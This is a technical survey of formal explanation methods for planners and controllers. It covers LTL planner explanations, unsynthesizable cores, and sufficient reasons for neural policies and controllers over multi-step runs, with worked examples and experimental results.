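Users who accept that a plan works may still ask why the planner didn't do something else. In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) answer such questions for planners whose objectives are LTL formulae. Each objective has a priority, and no number of lower-priority objectives can outweigh a higher one. Weights determine the trade-off among objectives of equal priority. The model must be deterministic, and each formula must be one that a finite run can conclusively satisfy or violate. For example, "eventually p" is satisfied once p is true, and "always p" is violated once p is false.

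Their example is a robot in a shop. It wants to leave holding an item, and it has a higher-priority rule never to leave with an item it hasn't bought. On this occasion it has no money, so it walks out empty-handed. Its owner asks why it never left the shop while holding the item. The program answers in four steps:

1. It checks that the premise is true of the run. If the robot had left with the item, the answer would be evidence of that.
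2. It plans for the opposite of the premise and ignores all other objectives. If no run achieves the opposite, it answers that this was impossible.
3. Otherwise it places the opposite above every other objective and plans again. This gives the best run in which the robot does leave with the item: it picks the item up and walks out.
4. It returns the objectives that each run breaks, with evidence.

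In the actual run, the robot fails to meet its objective of leaving with the item, but in the alternative it would break the rule against theft. A version of the system with a language interface answers a similar question by saying that the robot could have done it, "but that would have violated more important rules".

The evidence for each broken objective is the smallest set of events in the run that proves the objective broken, whether the other propositions are true or false. It is therefore a minimum sufficient reason for the breach. For the theft, the evidence is three events at step 2: the robot has left, it is holding the item, and it hasn't bought the item.

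Evidence that something never happened is longer. Suppose the robot does have money, and picks up the item, buys it and leaves. To prove that it never left with the item still on the shelf, the evidence needs one event for each of the four states in the run. At steps 1 and 2, either "not left" or "not on the shelf" is enough, so there are four different smallest sets. A reader who knew the shop's rules would need only the single event "not on the shelf at step 3". A run ends when the robot leaves, so it can only have left at the last step. The sets are larger because the definition lets the other propositions vary freely, even in ways those rules forbid.

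The answer as a whole is not minimal, because it lists every objective that either run breaks, including any that both break equally. Kasenberg and colleagues leave trimming the list to the interface. The events also don't prove the comparison between the runs. They show that walking out with the unpaid item is theft, but not that the robot had no honest way to leave with it. For that, the owner has to trust that the planner found the best alternative.

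The planner tracks progress on each objective with a small automaton and searches over combinations of the world's state and the automata's states. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the method scales poorly. In an earlier study by the same group, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the system's dialogues above two baselines for intelligibility and for how well they conveyed the way the system works, but above only one of them for trust. The baselines used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in wording, so Kasenberg and colleagues say the study is not evidence for the algorithm itself.

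### Requirements that make every controller impossible

Sometimes the decision that needs explaining is a refusal. A synthesis tool takes a temporal specification and tries to build a controller that is guaranteed to meet it. If a user orders a robot to follow her everywhere and also to stay out of the kitchen, no such controller exists, because she may walk into the kitchen. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) explains such failures by identifying the part of the specification that causes them.

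The specifications have the form "assumptions about the environment imply requirements on the robot". An unsynthesizable core is a subset of the requirements that no controller can satisfy under the same assumptions. It is minimal if a controller exists for every smaller subset of it. In the language of sufficient reasons, the elements are requirements and the decision is "no controller". As long as the assumptions stay the same and the core stays in the specification, no controller exists, whatever other requirements the user adds or drops.

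In one example, a robot has four requirements: it starts at the left end of a row of rooms, it must stay out of room 5 whenever it senses a person, it must always keep its camera on, and it must keep visiting a goal on the far side of room 5. If the person sensor stays on forever, the robot can never reach the goal. The camera has nothing to do with this, so the core consists of the other three requirements. An earlier tool by the same researchers highlighted all the rules about permitted moves, including the one about the camera.

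To find a core, the program first identifies one goal the robot cannot reach and one starting state from which the robot fails. It then runs the deletion algorithm on the safety requirements, which restrict what the robot may do at each step, using a synthesis check instead of the consistency test. One pass is enough here too, because removing requirements can only make the robot's task easier. Raman and Kress-Gazit don't aim for minimum cores because they know of no practical algorithm for finding them.

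Each check is slow, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, and that number doubles with every proposition. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore use a Boolean solver where they can. They write out the requirements for a fixed number of steps, add the requirement that the robot end at the goal, and use the solver to find a minimal contradictory subset. If the number of steps is too small, the subset is a poor explanation. In the example with the row of rooms, eight steps or fewer give a subset that contains only the map, because the robot couldn't reach the goal that quickly even if room 5 were open. With nine or more, the subset includes the rule about room 5. They know of no efficient way to find the right number in advance and use 15 steps for most of their examples.

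The evaluation uses worked examples and no benchmark. Most solver calls took less than a millisecond, but each call took about a minute in one variant where the robot had to follow a person and never enter room 5.

A user who wants to repair the specification must change something in every minimal core, since any core left intact is enough to cause another refusal. She can also question the assumptions, which the method holds fixed. If she can assume that the person always leaves eventually, the robot can wait in the room next door until the way is clear, and the three requirements no longer conflict.

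Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends this kind of explanation to hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a water level. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so a planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Sarwar takes a discrete path that might lead to the goal, writes its continuous dynamics as linear constraints, and extracts an irreducible infeasible set, meaning constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. Each set rules out only one path, so a full explanation of why no plan exists needs a set for every path. Sarwar also looks for waypoints that every plan must pass. These can shorten the explanation, since if the system cannot reach one, what comes after it doesn't need checking.

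### What is fixed never appears in the reason

| Elements of the reason | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | visit frequencies and the alternatives' values | the other rewards, down to their floors | fewest terms |
| Formulae in a knowledge base | the user's own formulae, unless they conflict with the explanation | every fact and action, within the formulae kept | no removable formula, or lowest cost |
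| Events in a run | the broken objective | all other propositions at every step | fewest events for each broken objective |
| Requirements | assumptions, one starting state and one goal | the other safety requirements, and the choice of controller | no removable safety requirement |

The choice of what to hold fixed can matter more to the user than the difference between minimal and minimum. Suppose the owner of the robot without money requires it to bring the item out and never to steal. If the lack of money is a fixed assumption of the model, the unsynthesizable core consists of those two requirements, and the owner will conclude that they contradict each other. If the lack of money is a formula in a knowledge base, every support for "this is impossible" includes it, and she can see that giving the robot money would solve the problem. A method that varies only the facts about the starting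 state would also include the missing money, but it would leave out the rule that buying requires it.

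## Which facts about the starting state guarantee a whole sequence of actions?

Selvey and colleagues let only the facts about the starting state vary. They hold fixed the policy, the goal and the rules about what actions do. This suits a user who has received a list of actions from a neural network and wants to know what about the present situation led to it.

If a program explains each action separately, using the state where the policy chose it, the explanation may refer to facts that earlier actions made true. For example, a robot may unlock a door because it is holding a key that it picked up one step earlier, but it wasn't holding the key at the start. Since actions have deterministic effects, the starting state and the actions taken determine every later state, so a program that has the planning model can trace the reasons back to the start.

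### A partial state that fixes the sequence

A partial state gives values to some variables and leaves the others open. A completion of it is a full state that agrees with it and fills in the rest. Suppose that from the starting state s the policy's first n actions are a₁, …, aₙ. A sufficient reason for this sequence is a partial state z, taken from s, such that

for every completion of z, the policy's first n actions are a₁, …, aₙ.

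With n = 1, this is the definition for a single decision. Any reason for n actions is also a reason for the first n − 1 of them, so a minimum reason never gets smaller as the sequence gets longer.

Selvey and colleagues assume that the policy recommends only actions whose preconditions hold. They add a marker action that has no effect and that the policy chooses exactly when it has reached the goal. If the sequence ends with the marker, the reason also guarantees success, because the same actions lead to the goal from every completion of z. If the policy instead loops forever without reaching the goal, a reason for the first L × N actions covers the entire infinite run, where L is the length of the loop and N is the number of states. N is usually enormous, and a better bound may exist.

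### One copy of the network per step

The obvious way to test z is to write the whole run as one set of constraints. These describe an unknown starting state that agrees with z, the states that follow when a₁, a₂ and so on are applied in turn, and the policy's choice in each of those states. The last constraint requires at least one choice to differ from the actual one. The constraints apply the original actions even after the policy has made a different choice, but this doesn't affect the result, because one difference is enough to show that z is not sufficient. The deletion algorithm can then find a minimal reason with one test per variable.

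Each test grows with the length of the sequence. For twenty actions, the constraints contain twenty copies each of the state variables and the neural network. If the network has 20 ReLU neurons, the number of combinations of cases rises from about a million for one action to about 10¹²⁰ for twenty. Selvey and colleagues found the method impractical beyond short sequences.

### Testing each step separately

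Their main result is a theorem that splits the large test into small ones. It carries the partial state forward through the actions:

z₁ = z, and zᵢ₊₁ is zᵢ with the effects of aᵢ written over it.

A variable that the action sets takes its new value, even if it was open before. All other variables stay as they were, known or open. According to the theorem, z is a sufficient reason for the whole sequence if and only if each zᵢ is a sufficient reason for the single decision aᵢ. Each test therefore needs only one copy of the network, however long the sequence is.

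If every zᵢ passes its test, then z guarantees the whole sequence of actions. In any completion of z, the policy chooses a₁ because z₁ guarantees it. Applying a₁ gives a state that agrees with z₂, so the policy chooses a₂, and so on to the end.

For the other direction, suppose z guarantees the sequence. Could z₂ still fail its test? It could if some completion of z₂ gave a different decision but no completion of z ever led to it. The proof excludes this by running the action backwards:

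1. Take any completion of z₂.
2. Leave every variable that a₁ doesn't set at its present value.
3. Give each variable that a₁ does set the value it has in z, or any value at all if z leaves it open.

The resulting state is a completion of z. The action a₁ is possible in it, because the policy chooses a₁ in every completion of z and never chooses an impossible action. Applying a₁ leads back to the state in the first line. So every completion of z₂ results from applying a₁ in some completion of z, and the policy must choose a₂ in every completion of z₂. The same argument works for the later steps.

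A reason therefore always includes every precondition that no earlier action provides. If z omitted one, some completion of z would make the action that needs it impossible.

To find a minimal reason, the program runs the deletion algorithm on z. For each variable it tries to remove, it tests the steps in order until one fails. If an action sets the variable, the program can stop there, since the variable then has the same value regardless of its starting value. With n steps and m variables, this takes at most n × m tests.

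Merging minimal reasons for each step would also give a sufficient reason, but perhaps not a minimal one. Suppose a policy sends a driver to a toll gate in two stages if she has a motorway pass or cash, and she has both. The reason found for the first stage might be the pass, and the reason found for the second might be the cash. The merged reason would then contain both, although either is enough. Removing a fact from all steps at once avoids this.

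### Why "sunny" stays in the explanation

The running example in the 2023 paper is a driver called Yvette, who has to take a toll road to reach her holiday destination. She can pay cash at the gate or buy a weekly pass online, which is expensive and only worth it for several trips in a week. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home without cash or a pass. Her policy has four rules:

1. If she has passed the toll gate, has a pass or has cash, drive towards the destination.
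2. Otherwise, if she isn't at the cash machine, drive there.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, withdraw cash.
4. Otherwise, buy a pass online.

She therefore drives to the cash machine, withdraws cash, drives to the gate, pays and drives on. The program tries to remove each fact from the starting state:

| Fact removed | Steps tested | A case with a different action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 1 to 5 | none | drop |
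| sunny | 1 and 2 | in the rain, she buys a pass at step 2 | keep |
| no cash | 1 | with cash, she heads for the destination | keep |
| no pass | 1 | with a pass, she heads for the destination | keep |
| at home | 1 | already at the machine, she withdraws cash | keep |

This takes ten tests, out of a maximum of 25 for five steps and five variables. Changing any of the four remaining facts by itself changes the sequence, so every sufficient reason includes all four, and together they form the only minimal one.

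"Sunny" matters only at the second step. The reason for the first action alone is that Yvette is at home with no cash and no pass, so a tool that explained only the next action would not have mentioned the weather. Yvette could also withdraw cash and carry out the same plan in the rain, so the weather is in the reason only because the policy uses it to select the second action.

On a rainy day, the policy sends Yvette to the cash machine and then has her buy the expensive pass online, which she could have done at home. The list of four facts shows that the weather plays a part, but not that the policy handles rain so badly. When they introduce the example, Selvey and colleagues suggest that "sunny" in an explanation might mean that a network has learned to avoid trips to the cash machine in the rain. This policy makes the trip anyway, so that guess, though natural, would be wrong here. The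 counterexample from the failed test shows what the policy does in the rain, and a tool could show it to the user with almost no extra computation because the solver has already produced it.

### Experiments on neural policies in 2023

Selvey and colleagues tested the method on Action Schema Networks (ASNets), which use the relational structure of a planning problem to learn policies for a whole family of problems (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, *ASNets*, 2019). An ASNet has one small module for each action and one for each proposition, such as "ball 3 is in room A". It connects an action to a proposition if the proposition appears in the action's precondition or effect. Modules for the same kind of action share weights, so a network trained on three balls also works for ten, but with ten balls it has more modules and the solver has more constraints to handle.

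The researchers ran the Gurobi solver on a 64-core machine. To keep the constraints manageable, they trained sparse policies, in which many weights are so close to zero that whole modules can be removed. Ordinary ASNets for larger puzzles and parking problems were too large for the solver. They kept four domains and tried to explain a run only if the policy reached the goal within 150 steps. They allowed three hours for each explanation, or four for Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between two rooms.

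| Domain | Problems | Policy reached the goal | Explained in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking 2 to 10 blocks) | 90 | 71% | all of those |
| Gripper (1 to 15 balls) | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| n-Puzzle (three sliding tiles on a 2×2 grid) | 11 | 100% | all |
| Parking (2 cars, 2 to 4 kerbs) | 22 | 55% | all of those |

These are small problems. The 11 puzzles are all the solvable starting positions on a 2×2 grid except the goal. The experiments also leave out every run in which the policy failed, even though the definition covers them and a user might well want a failure explained more than a success.

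#### Size

Every reason was smaller than the network's input. In Gripper, except in the problems with 1, 2 and 14 balls, the reasons contained a quarter of the input propositions. These reasons leave out only redundant propositions, so the user still has to read the location of every ball and of the robot. In the usual model of this domain, a ball can be in either of two rooms or either of two grippers, which takes four propositions, only one of them true. The robot's location and the state of its grippers take four more. With n balls, that makes 4n + 4 propositions, and the n + 1 true locations are exactly a quarter of them.

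The small reasons in n-Puzzle have a similar cause. Many input propositions specify which squares are adjacent, and they cannot appear in a reason because the grid never changes. In Blocksworld, many propositions are false throughout the plan and irrelevant to it, and others follow from a few true ones. Selvey and colleagues treat the share of the input that a reason includes as a measure of how easy the reason is to interpret. They did not test this with users, and the Gripper result suggests that the share depends as much on the model's description of the world as on the policy.

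#### Time

The solver took up most of the running time. In Gripper, the plans had 3 to 41 actions, and an explanation needed 16 to 1,442 solver calls. Blocksworld needed even more, 17 to 2,176, but it scaled best because each call was relatively easy. Ties slowed Gripper down most. The network often gives exactly the same score to picking up different balls, and a fixed order then decides between them. The solver has to take this order into account, or it will report a tied action as a counterexample even though the policy would never choose it. The extra constraints that encode the order are slow to solve, so the program adds them only when a tie occurs.

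Tests also tended to get harder as the program removed more facts, because proving that no counterexample exists takes longer with more variables open. Counterexamples become easier to find, but whenever the solver finds one, the program puts the fact back, so it never reaches the stage where most tests are easy.

The method that uses one copy of the network per step was 5 to 10 times slower on these problems. It worked on n-Puzzle and Parking, where plans have at most six actions, but failed on Gripper with more than four balls and on the largest Blocksworld problems.

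#### Order of removal

For each variable, the researchers estimated how close changing its value could bring the policy to choosing a different action at any step of the run. They then removed variables from the least to the most sensitive, and again in the opposite order. The order made only a moderate difference to the size of the reasons and the running time, except in Parking. But on the traffic-sign network of De Palma and colleagues, a better order halved the average size of the reasons. For planning, the researchers tested only two orders, both based on one measure of sensitivity, so other orders might still give shorter reasons.

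A program that looked for minimum reasons would not depend on the order. Selvey and colleagues leave this to future work and expect it to need a different decomposition. In principle, though, the hitting-set search for single decisions could work here, since it needs only a test and, when the test fails, a starting state as a counterexample. The theorem supplies the test, and its proof shows how to trace a counterexample at the first failing step back to a starting state. The search might not be fast enough, because each check may take as many solver calls as there are steps.

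### Where the decomposition breaks down

The theorem depends on partial states being able to describe exactly which states can arise after each action. Two common features of planning models prevent this.

One is conditional effects, which occur only in some circumstances. Suppose that withdrawing money gives Yvette cash only if her account isn't empty, and that the partial state leaves open whether it is. After the withdrawal, she has either both money in the account and cash in hand, or neither. A partial state can fix a variable or leave it open, but it can't represent a link between two open variables. If it leaves both open, it also allows money in the account and no cash in hand, which no starting state leads to. The method with one copy per step avoids this problem because it works out every later state in full from the unknown starting state.

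The other is background knowledge, meaning rules about which states are possible. Such rules can shorten explanations considerably, and for single decisions it is enough to add them to the solver's constraints. With the decomposition, information can get lost between steps. Suppose every driver always has cash, a pass or a payment app. Yvette has no cash, so she must have a pass or the app. Once she has withdrawn cash, the cash alone satisfies the rule, so the solver at the next step may consider states in which she has neither a pass nor the app. If the policy would act differently in one of those impossible states, the test fails and the program keeps a fact it could have dropped. The reason still guarantees the sequence, but it may not be minimal.

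When actions have uncertain effects, one starting state can lead to many runs. Selvey and colleagues propose explaining the whole tree of actions that can follow with non-zero probability. Their method carries the partial state forward and tests it on every branch. If each action has two possible outcomes, ten steps can involve 1,023 decisions instead of ten. If the policy itself is random, the solver must also show that the policy could not return any other probability distribution over actions.

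*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unified framework for generating causal explanations for Markov decision processes and similar models, with non-technical users in mind. The framework covers causes rather than guarantees, so it does not fill the gap left by the theorem.

### Work since 2023

No direct extension of the theorem seems to have appeared by October 2026. The 2023 paper was part of TUPLES, a European project on planning and scheduling. A report on the project at CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists the paper as the project's work on abductive explanations of neural policies. It also describes turning graph neural networks into logical formulae, which explains a policy as a whole instead of one run. The project's explanation papers of 2024 and 2025 instead extended conflict-based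 explanations, which show users which of their wishes for a plan exclude one another, to problems with numbers and probabilities.

Other researchers have applied abductive explanations to new kinds of systems. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* cites 2025 work on ranking functions and 2026 work on finite-state machines.

The solver remains the bottleneck, and it is unclear how much the faster methods of 2025 and 2026 would help. Most of them let each open input move only slightly from its actual value, but an open variable in a planning state, such as whether Yvette has a pass, can take any of its possible values. Many of the speedups were also on ReLU networks. ASNets use a different activation function, which follows the curve eˣ − 1 for negative inputs, and the solver has to approximate that curve with straight pieces.

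## Which inputs guarantee a neural controller's actions over several steps?

When a robot turns on the spot, it sees a new part of the room, and its earlier readings do not determine what is there. Facts about its starting state can therefore guarantee its later actions only in special cases. Selvey and colleagues avoid this problem because every action in their planning models has exactly one result. For neural controllers, Bassan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a reason may include readings from any step of the run.

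### Readings from every step

A run of k steps consists of the states s₁, …, sₖ and the actions a₁, …, aₖ that the network N chooses in them. Each state is a list of readings. A transition relation T describes how the states follow one another: T(x, a, x′) holds if x′ is a possible next state after action a in state x. It may allow many next states. A reason for the run is a list of sets E = (E₁, …, Eₖ), where Eᵢ contains the readings held at their actual values at step i. It is sufficient if

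for all states x₁, …, xₖ: if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i.

With k = 1, this is the definition for a single decision. The size of a reason is the total number of readings in its sets, so a sensor included at two steps counts twice.

The transition relation can make one reading do the work of several. Bassan and colleagues show this with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, its minimal reasons are one input alone and the other two together. The braking car has the same pattern, so their example carries over to it:

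| Step | obstacle | wet | fast | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | brake |
| 2 | true | true | false | brake |

Suppose the only link between the two steps is that "obstacle" keeps its value. If "obstacle" is true at step 1, the car brakes at both steps whatever the other readings are. The reason is ({obstacle}, ∅), with nothing held at step 2. Without the link, a sufficient reason would have to include "obstacle" at step 2, because a slow car brakes only for an obstacle.

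The links are similar in TurtleBot, a wheeled robot that Bassan and colleagues tested. It measures the distance to obstacles in seven directions, 30 degrees apart. When it turns by 30 degrees, six of the seven distances shift one place in the list and one new distance appears. Fixing a distance at step 1 therefore fixes it for as long as that direction stays in view, so a reason needs to include later distances only for directions that have newly come into view.

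### Four ways to search

The most direct method unrolls the run, so each query contains one copy of the network per step, as in the large test for planners. Here, the transition relation links the copies. Deletion then finds a minimal reason and a hitting-set search finds a minimum one, but the queries soon become too large.

The method that needs the least computation explains each step independently, ignoring the transition relation, and then merges the results. The merged reason may not be minimal. For the car, a minimum reason at each step gives ({obstacle}, {obstacle}), but the transition relation makes the second "obstacle" redundant.

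The forward method takes the transition relation into account but needs only one copy of the network per query. It starts by holding every reading fixed at every step. It runs the deletion algorithm on step 1, testing only whether a₁ can change. It then keeps the readings that remain at step 1 and runs the algorithm on step 2, testing whether a₂ can change given the readings still held at both steps and the transition relation between them. The earlier actions are already guaranteed by then, so the program can write them into the constraints without encoding the network again. If it tries to delete "obstacle" last at each step, it returns ({obstacle}, ∅) for the car. To look for a minimum reason, the program combines every sufficient set at step 1 with every possible set at step 2, and so on, and returns the smallest combination that guarantees all the actions.

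The backward method starts from contrastive sets, because a smallest set of readings that hits all of them is a minimum reason. Small contrastive sets are often easy to find, since neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The program first finds contrastive sets for each step in isolation. At the car's second step, {obstacle} is one, because a slow car does not brake on a clear road. The program then works back through the run to find out whether this change could really occur. There are three possible answers:

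- The set is independent if the change can occur while all earlier readings stay as they were. This is the case if nothing links "obstacle" at step 2 to step 1.
- It is dependent if the change also requires changes at earlier steps. If "obstacle" keeps its value, the road can be clear at step 2 only if it was also clear at step 1, so the contrastive set for the run contains "obstacle" at both steps.
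- It is spurious if no earlier changes make it possible, for example because the sensor always reports an obstacle after the first step. The program discards it.

When a set is not independent, the program tries every non-empty set of readings at the previous step (255 sets for eight readings). It may then have to do the same for the step before that. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it ends quickly if readings depend only on the step just before.

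For the car with the link, the program finds three contrastive sets. Two contain only inputs from step 1, {obstacle, wet} and {obstacle, fast}, and the third contains "obstacle" at both steps. "Obstacle at step 1" is in all three sets, so it is a minimum reason by itself.

### When the forward method keeps too much

Bassan and colleagues claim that the forward method returns a minimal reason. On the car's run, whether it does depends on the order of removal. Suppose the program tries "obstacle" first at each step. At step 1, it drops "obstacle" and then has to keep "wet" and "fast". At step 2, it has to keep "obstacle", because the slow car would not brake the second time on a clear road. The result is ({wet, fast}, {obstacle}).

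But if there is an obstacle at step 2, the link means there was also one at step 1, so the car brakes at both steps whatever the other readings are. The reading "obstacle at step 2" is a sufficient reason, and "wet" and "fast" are redundant.

The proof in the paper's appendix shows only that if the test at step i finds no counterexample, and all later readings are still held, then no action in the run can change. The forward method therefore always returns a sufficient reason. A minimal reason also requires the converse, that whenever the test finds a counterexample, some action changes in at least one complete run. The test ignores the steps after i, so its counterexample may be a state that cannot lead to the readings held later. In the example, the program keeps "wet" because a fast car on a clear, dry road would not brake at step 1, even though no run with an obstacle at step 2 contains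 that state.

The program could remove "wet" and "fast" with a second round of deletion on the complete unrolled run, but this would bring back the large queries that the forward method was designed to avoid.

Another option is to change the definition, because the formula allows a reading to help guarantee an action that came before it. Suppose the car has an extra reading, "warm brakes", which is true exactly when the car braked at the previous step. It brakes at step 1 because it is fast on a clear, wet road, and at step 2 because there is an obstacle on a dry road. "Warm brakes at step 2" and "obstacle at step 2" together guarantee both actions, and no smaller set does. But the brakes are warm because of the first braking, so their warmth cannot explain it. The forward method returns "wet" and "fast" at step 1 and "obstacle" at step 2, which is a larger reason but a much better explanation.

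A stricter definition would require each action to follow from readings up to and including its own step. The forward method finds minimal reasons under this definition, because each reading it keeps has a counterexample at its own step, and removing more readings later cannot rule that counterexample out. Its exhaustive version finds minimum reasons under the same definition.

The difference matters for GridWorld, the other system in the experiments, where an agent moves one square at a time. Its position after a move shows which way it went. Suppose we fix its horizontal position at steps 1 and 6, with the second position five squares to the right of the first. These two inputs guarantee that the agent moved right five times, but they would guarantee this for any network, so we learn nothing about this one.

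The backward method can also return an insufficient set, because within each step the published pseudocode skips any set that contains a contrastive set it has already found, even if that smaller set later turns out to be spurious. Suppose a slow car meets an obstacle on a dry road at step 2, and the transition relation rules out a slow car on a clear road. Changing "obstacle" alone would stop the car from braking, but that state is impossible, so {obstacle} is spurious. Changing both "obstacle" and "fast" gives a fast car on a clear, dry road, which is possible and does not brake. The program never tries this pair because it contains "obstacle", so it may return a set that includes neither "obstacle" nor "fast" and is not sufficient. One consistency test on the unrolled run would detect the error.

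### Experiments on GridWorld and TurtleBot

The GridWorld agent must reach a target on a 10×10 grid. Its network receives eight readings: two coordinates for the agent, two for the target, and one obstacle reading for each of the four directions. TurtleBot's network receives nine: the seven distances, and the angle and distance to its target. The robot can go forward, turn left or turn right, but the runs contain only turns, except perhaps at the last step. The researchers trained both controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 8 neurons each for GridWorld and two of 32 each for TurtleBot.

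The researchers recorded 100 GridWorld runs of 6 to 14 steps, ten from each of ten agents, and 100 TurtleBot runs of 6 to 8 steps, each from a different agent. They then explained the first step of each run, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole run. This gave 931 executions for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot, many of which overlap. They used Marabou as the verifier and allowed three hours per step, or up to 42 hours for a 14-step execution.

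| System and goal | Method | Average time | Average size (range) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, minimal | unrolling | 304 s | 33 (5–112) | 98% |
| | independent | 1 s | 34 (5–97) | 99.9% |
| | forward | 1 s | 18 (5–78) | 99.7% |
| GridWorld, minimum | unrolling | 405 s | 14 (5–32) | 29.8% |
| | independent | 4 s | 35 (5–98) | 98.3% |
| | forward | 1,396 s | 7 (5–9) | 17.9% |
| | backward | 39 s | 7 (5–16) | 99.7% |
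| TurtleBot, minimal | unrolling | 1,084 s | 6 (2–12) | 91.2% |
| | independent | 1 s | 24 (4–54) | 100% |
| | forward | 764 s | 6 (2–10) | 97.1% |
| TurtleBot, minimum | unrolling | 2,228 s | 6 (2–10) | 27.1% |
| | independent | 77 s | 17 (2–37) | 100% |
| | forward | 637 s | 6 (2–11) | 28.8% |
| | backward | 267 s | 5 (2–10) | 96.8% |

For minimum reasons in GridWorld, the backward method took 39 seconds on average and solved 99.7 per cent of executions, while unrolling took 405 seconds and solved 29.8 per cent. These averages cover only solved executions, so they understate the difference. Every execution that unrolling failed to solve ran for at least three hours, and counting each as exactly three hours would raise unrolling's average to more than two hours.

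The forward method found minimal reasons about 300 times as fast as unrolling did in GridWorld, but only about 1.4 times as fast for TurtleBot. Explaining each step independently was always quick, but for TurtleBot it gave reasons containing 24 readings, compared with 6 for the forward method.

A minimal reason can still be useless to a reader. The largest one that unrolling found in GridWorld had 112 readings. A 14-step run has 112 readings in total, eight per step, so this reason was the complete record of the run. Minimum reasons were much shorter. In one eight-step run, five of the 64 readings were enough to guarantee every move. The five included part of the agent's location at the first step and one sensor at the sixth.

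However, the sizes of the minimum reasons in GridWorld are inconsistent. Those found by unrolling average 14 readings and go up to 32, while those found by the backward method average 7 and never exceed 16. The backward method solved all but about three executions, so the gap can hardly come from a different selection of runs. The stricter definition can't explain it either, since it can only make the backward method's reasons larger. Either unrolling did not always find a true minimum, or some of the backward method's sets are not sufficient. The extra test on the unrolled run would show which is the case.

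### How often LIME and SHAP find a sufficient reason

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, the two scoring tools, on the same executions. They let each tool choose as many readings as the backward method had returned, then checked whether the chosen set hit every contrastive set the backward method had found. The table gives the percentage that passed:

| System | Tool | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 or more |
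|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | LIME | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | LIME | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| | SHAP | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This test is hard because a tool can select only as many readings as a minimum reason contains, so one wrong choice means failure. Suppose a GridWorld decision has only one minimum reason, made up of five of the eight readings. There are 56 possible sets of five, so a random guess would be right about 2 per cent of the time, which is also SHAP's score. Both tools would pass more often if they could select more readings, but the experiment doesn't show how many more they would need. It does show that the highest-scoring readings seldom form a sufficient reason of minimum size, even for a single step.

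### Controllers in 2025 and 2026

Bassan and colleagues named larger systems as the main next step. No published work up to October 2026 seems to have computed sufficient reasons over several steps for a neural controller with more than 64 hidden neurons. Methods for single decisions handle much larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues report sufficient reasons that hold for small changes to the pixels for a ResNet, a deep image classifier. But these methods explain one output at a time and do not use a transition relation. The October 2026 preprint by Frenkel and Rutman Moshe covers whole runs, but it models controllers as finite-state machines instead of neural networks.

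The closest recent work on learned policies also explains one action at a time. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) start from the actual state and change one variable by one unit at a time, as long as the policy's action stays the same. The states they reach form a "robustness region". The method needs only the policy's outputs, so it is limited more by the number of states than by the size of the network. They tested it on a small taxi simulation and a 6×6 grid.

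A robustness region does not always translate into a short sufficient reason. In one state, the trained taxi policy picks up a passenger, and the region consists of three states that differ only in the destination. The simulation has four destinations, so the policy must take a different action for the fourth. Fixing the positions of the taxi and the passenger therefore does not guarantee the pickup, and a sufficient reason must also include the destination. Elashkin and Grumberg leave the explanation of whole runs to future work.

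*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) explains runs, but without a guarantee. It divides a TurtleBot's path around an obstacle into phases and fits a simple set of rules to samples from each selected phase. The rules use the two or three most influential of four features, namely the distance and angle to the target and to the nearest obstacle. These rules are approximations, so the controller may act differently even when the features in a rule have the same values.

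Researchers who verify controllers work with larger networks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a controller that must stop before reaching an obstacle. It has hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, about eleven times as many neurons as the TurtleBot networks, and the verification covers 238 steps. The program separately checks 10,000 cells that together cover the range of starting distances and speeds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It combines an image generator with the controller, so it needs only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two variables for the generator. Deletion on such a network would take four tests per step.

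Even so, checking several steps together remains difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists only three approaches that go beyond a single step, and two of these give only probabilistic guarantees. A common technique computes bounds on the states a system can reach and carries them forward from step to step, but the bounds become looser as the run gets longer. Reasons found with loose bounds could be far from minimal. Finding them would also take far more queries than checking one safety property, because deletion tests each reading in the run, and an eight-step TurtleBot run has 72 readings.

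## Which events guarantee that a finite run meets or breaks a temporal specification?

An engineer reading a robot's log often cares more about whether the whole run met a requirement than about any single action. Explaining that verdict means identifying the events in the run's trace that are the reason for it. The October 2026 preprint *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* develops such explanations for requirements written in LTLf, the version of temporal logic for finite runs.

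### Events that settle the verdict

Events can be negative: "not low at step 0" is as much an event as "low at step 1". A run of n steps with m propositions has n × m events. Let π be a run that breaks the requirement φ, and let E be a set of its events. E is a sufficient reason for the breach if

for every trace τ of the same length as π: if τ agrees with π on E, then τ breaks φ.

For a run that meets φ, the definition is the same with "not φ" in place of φ. The preprint proves that this definition is equivalent to the one for single decisions if we treat each event as an input to a classifier and the verdict as its output. The deletion algorithm therefore works here too.

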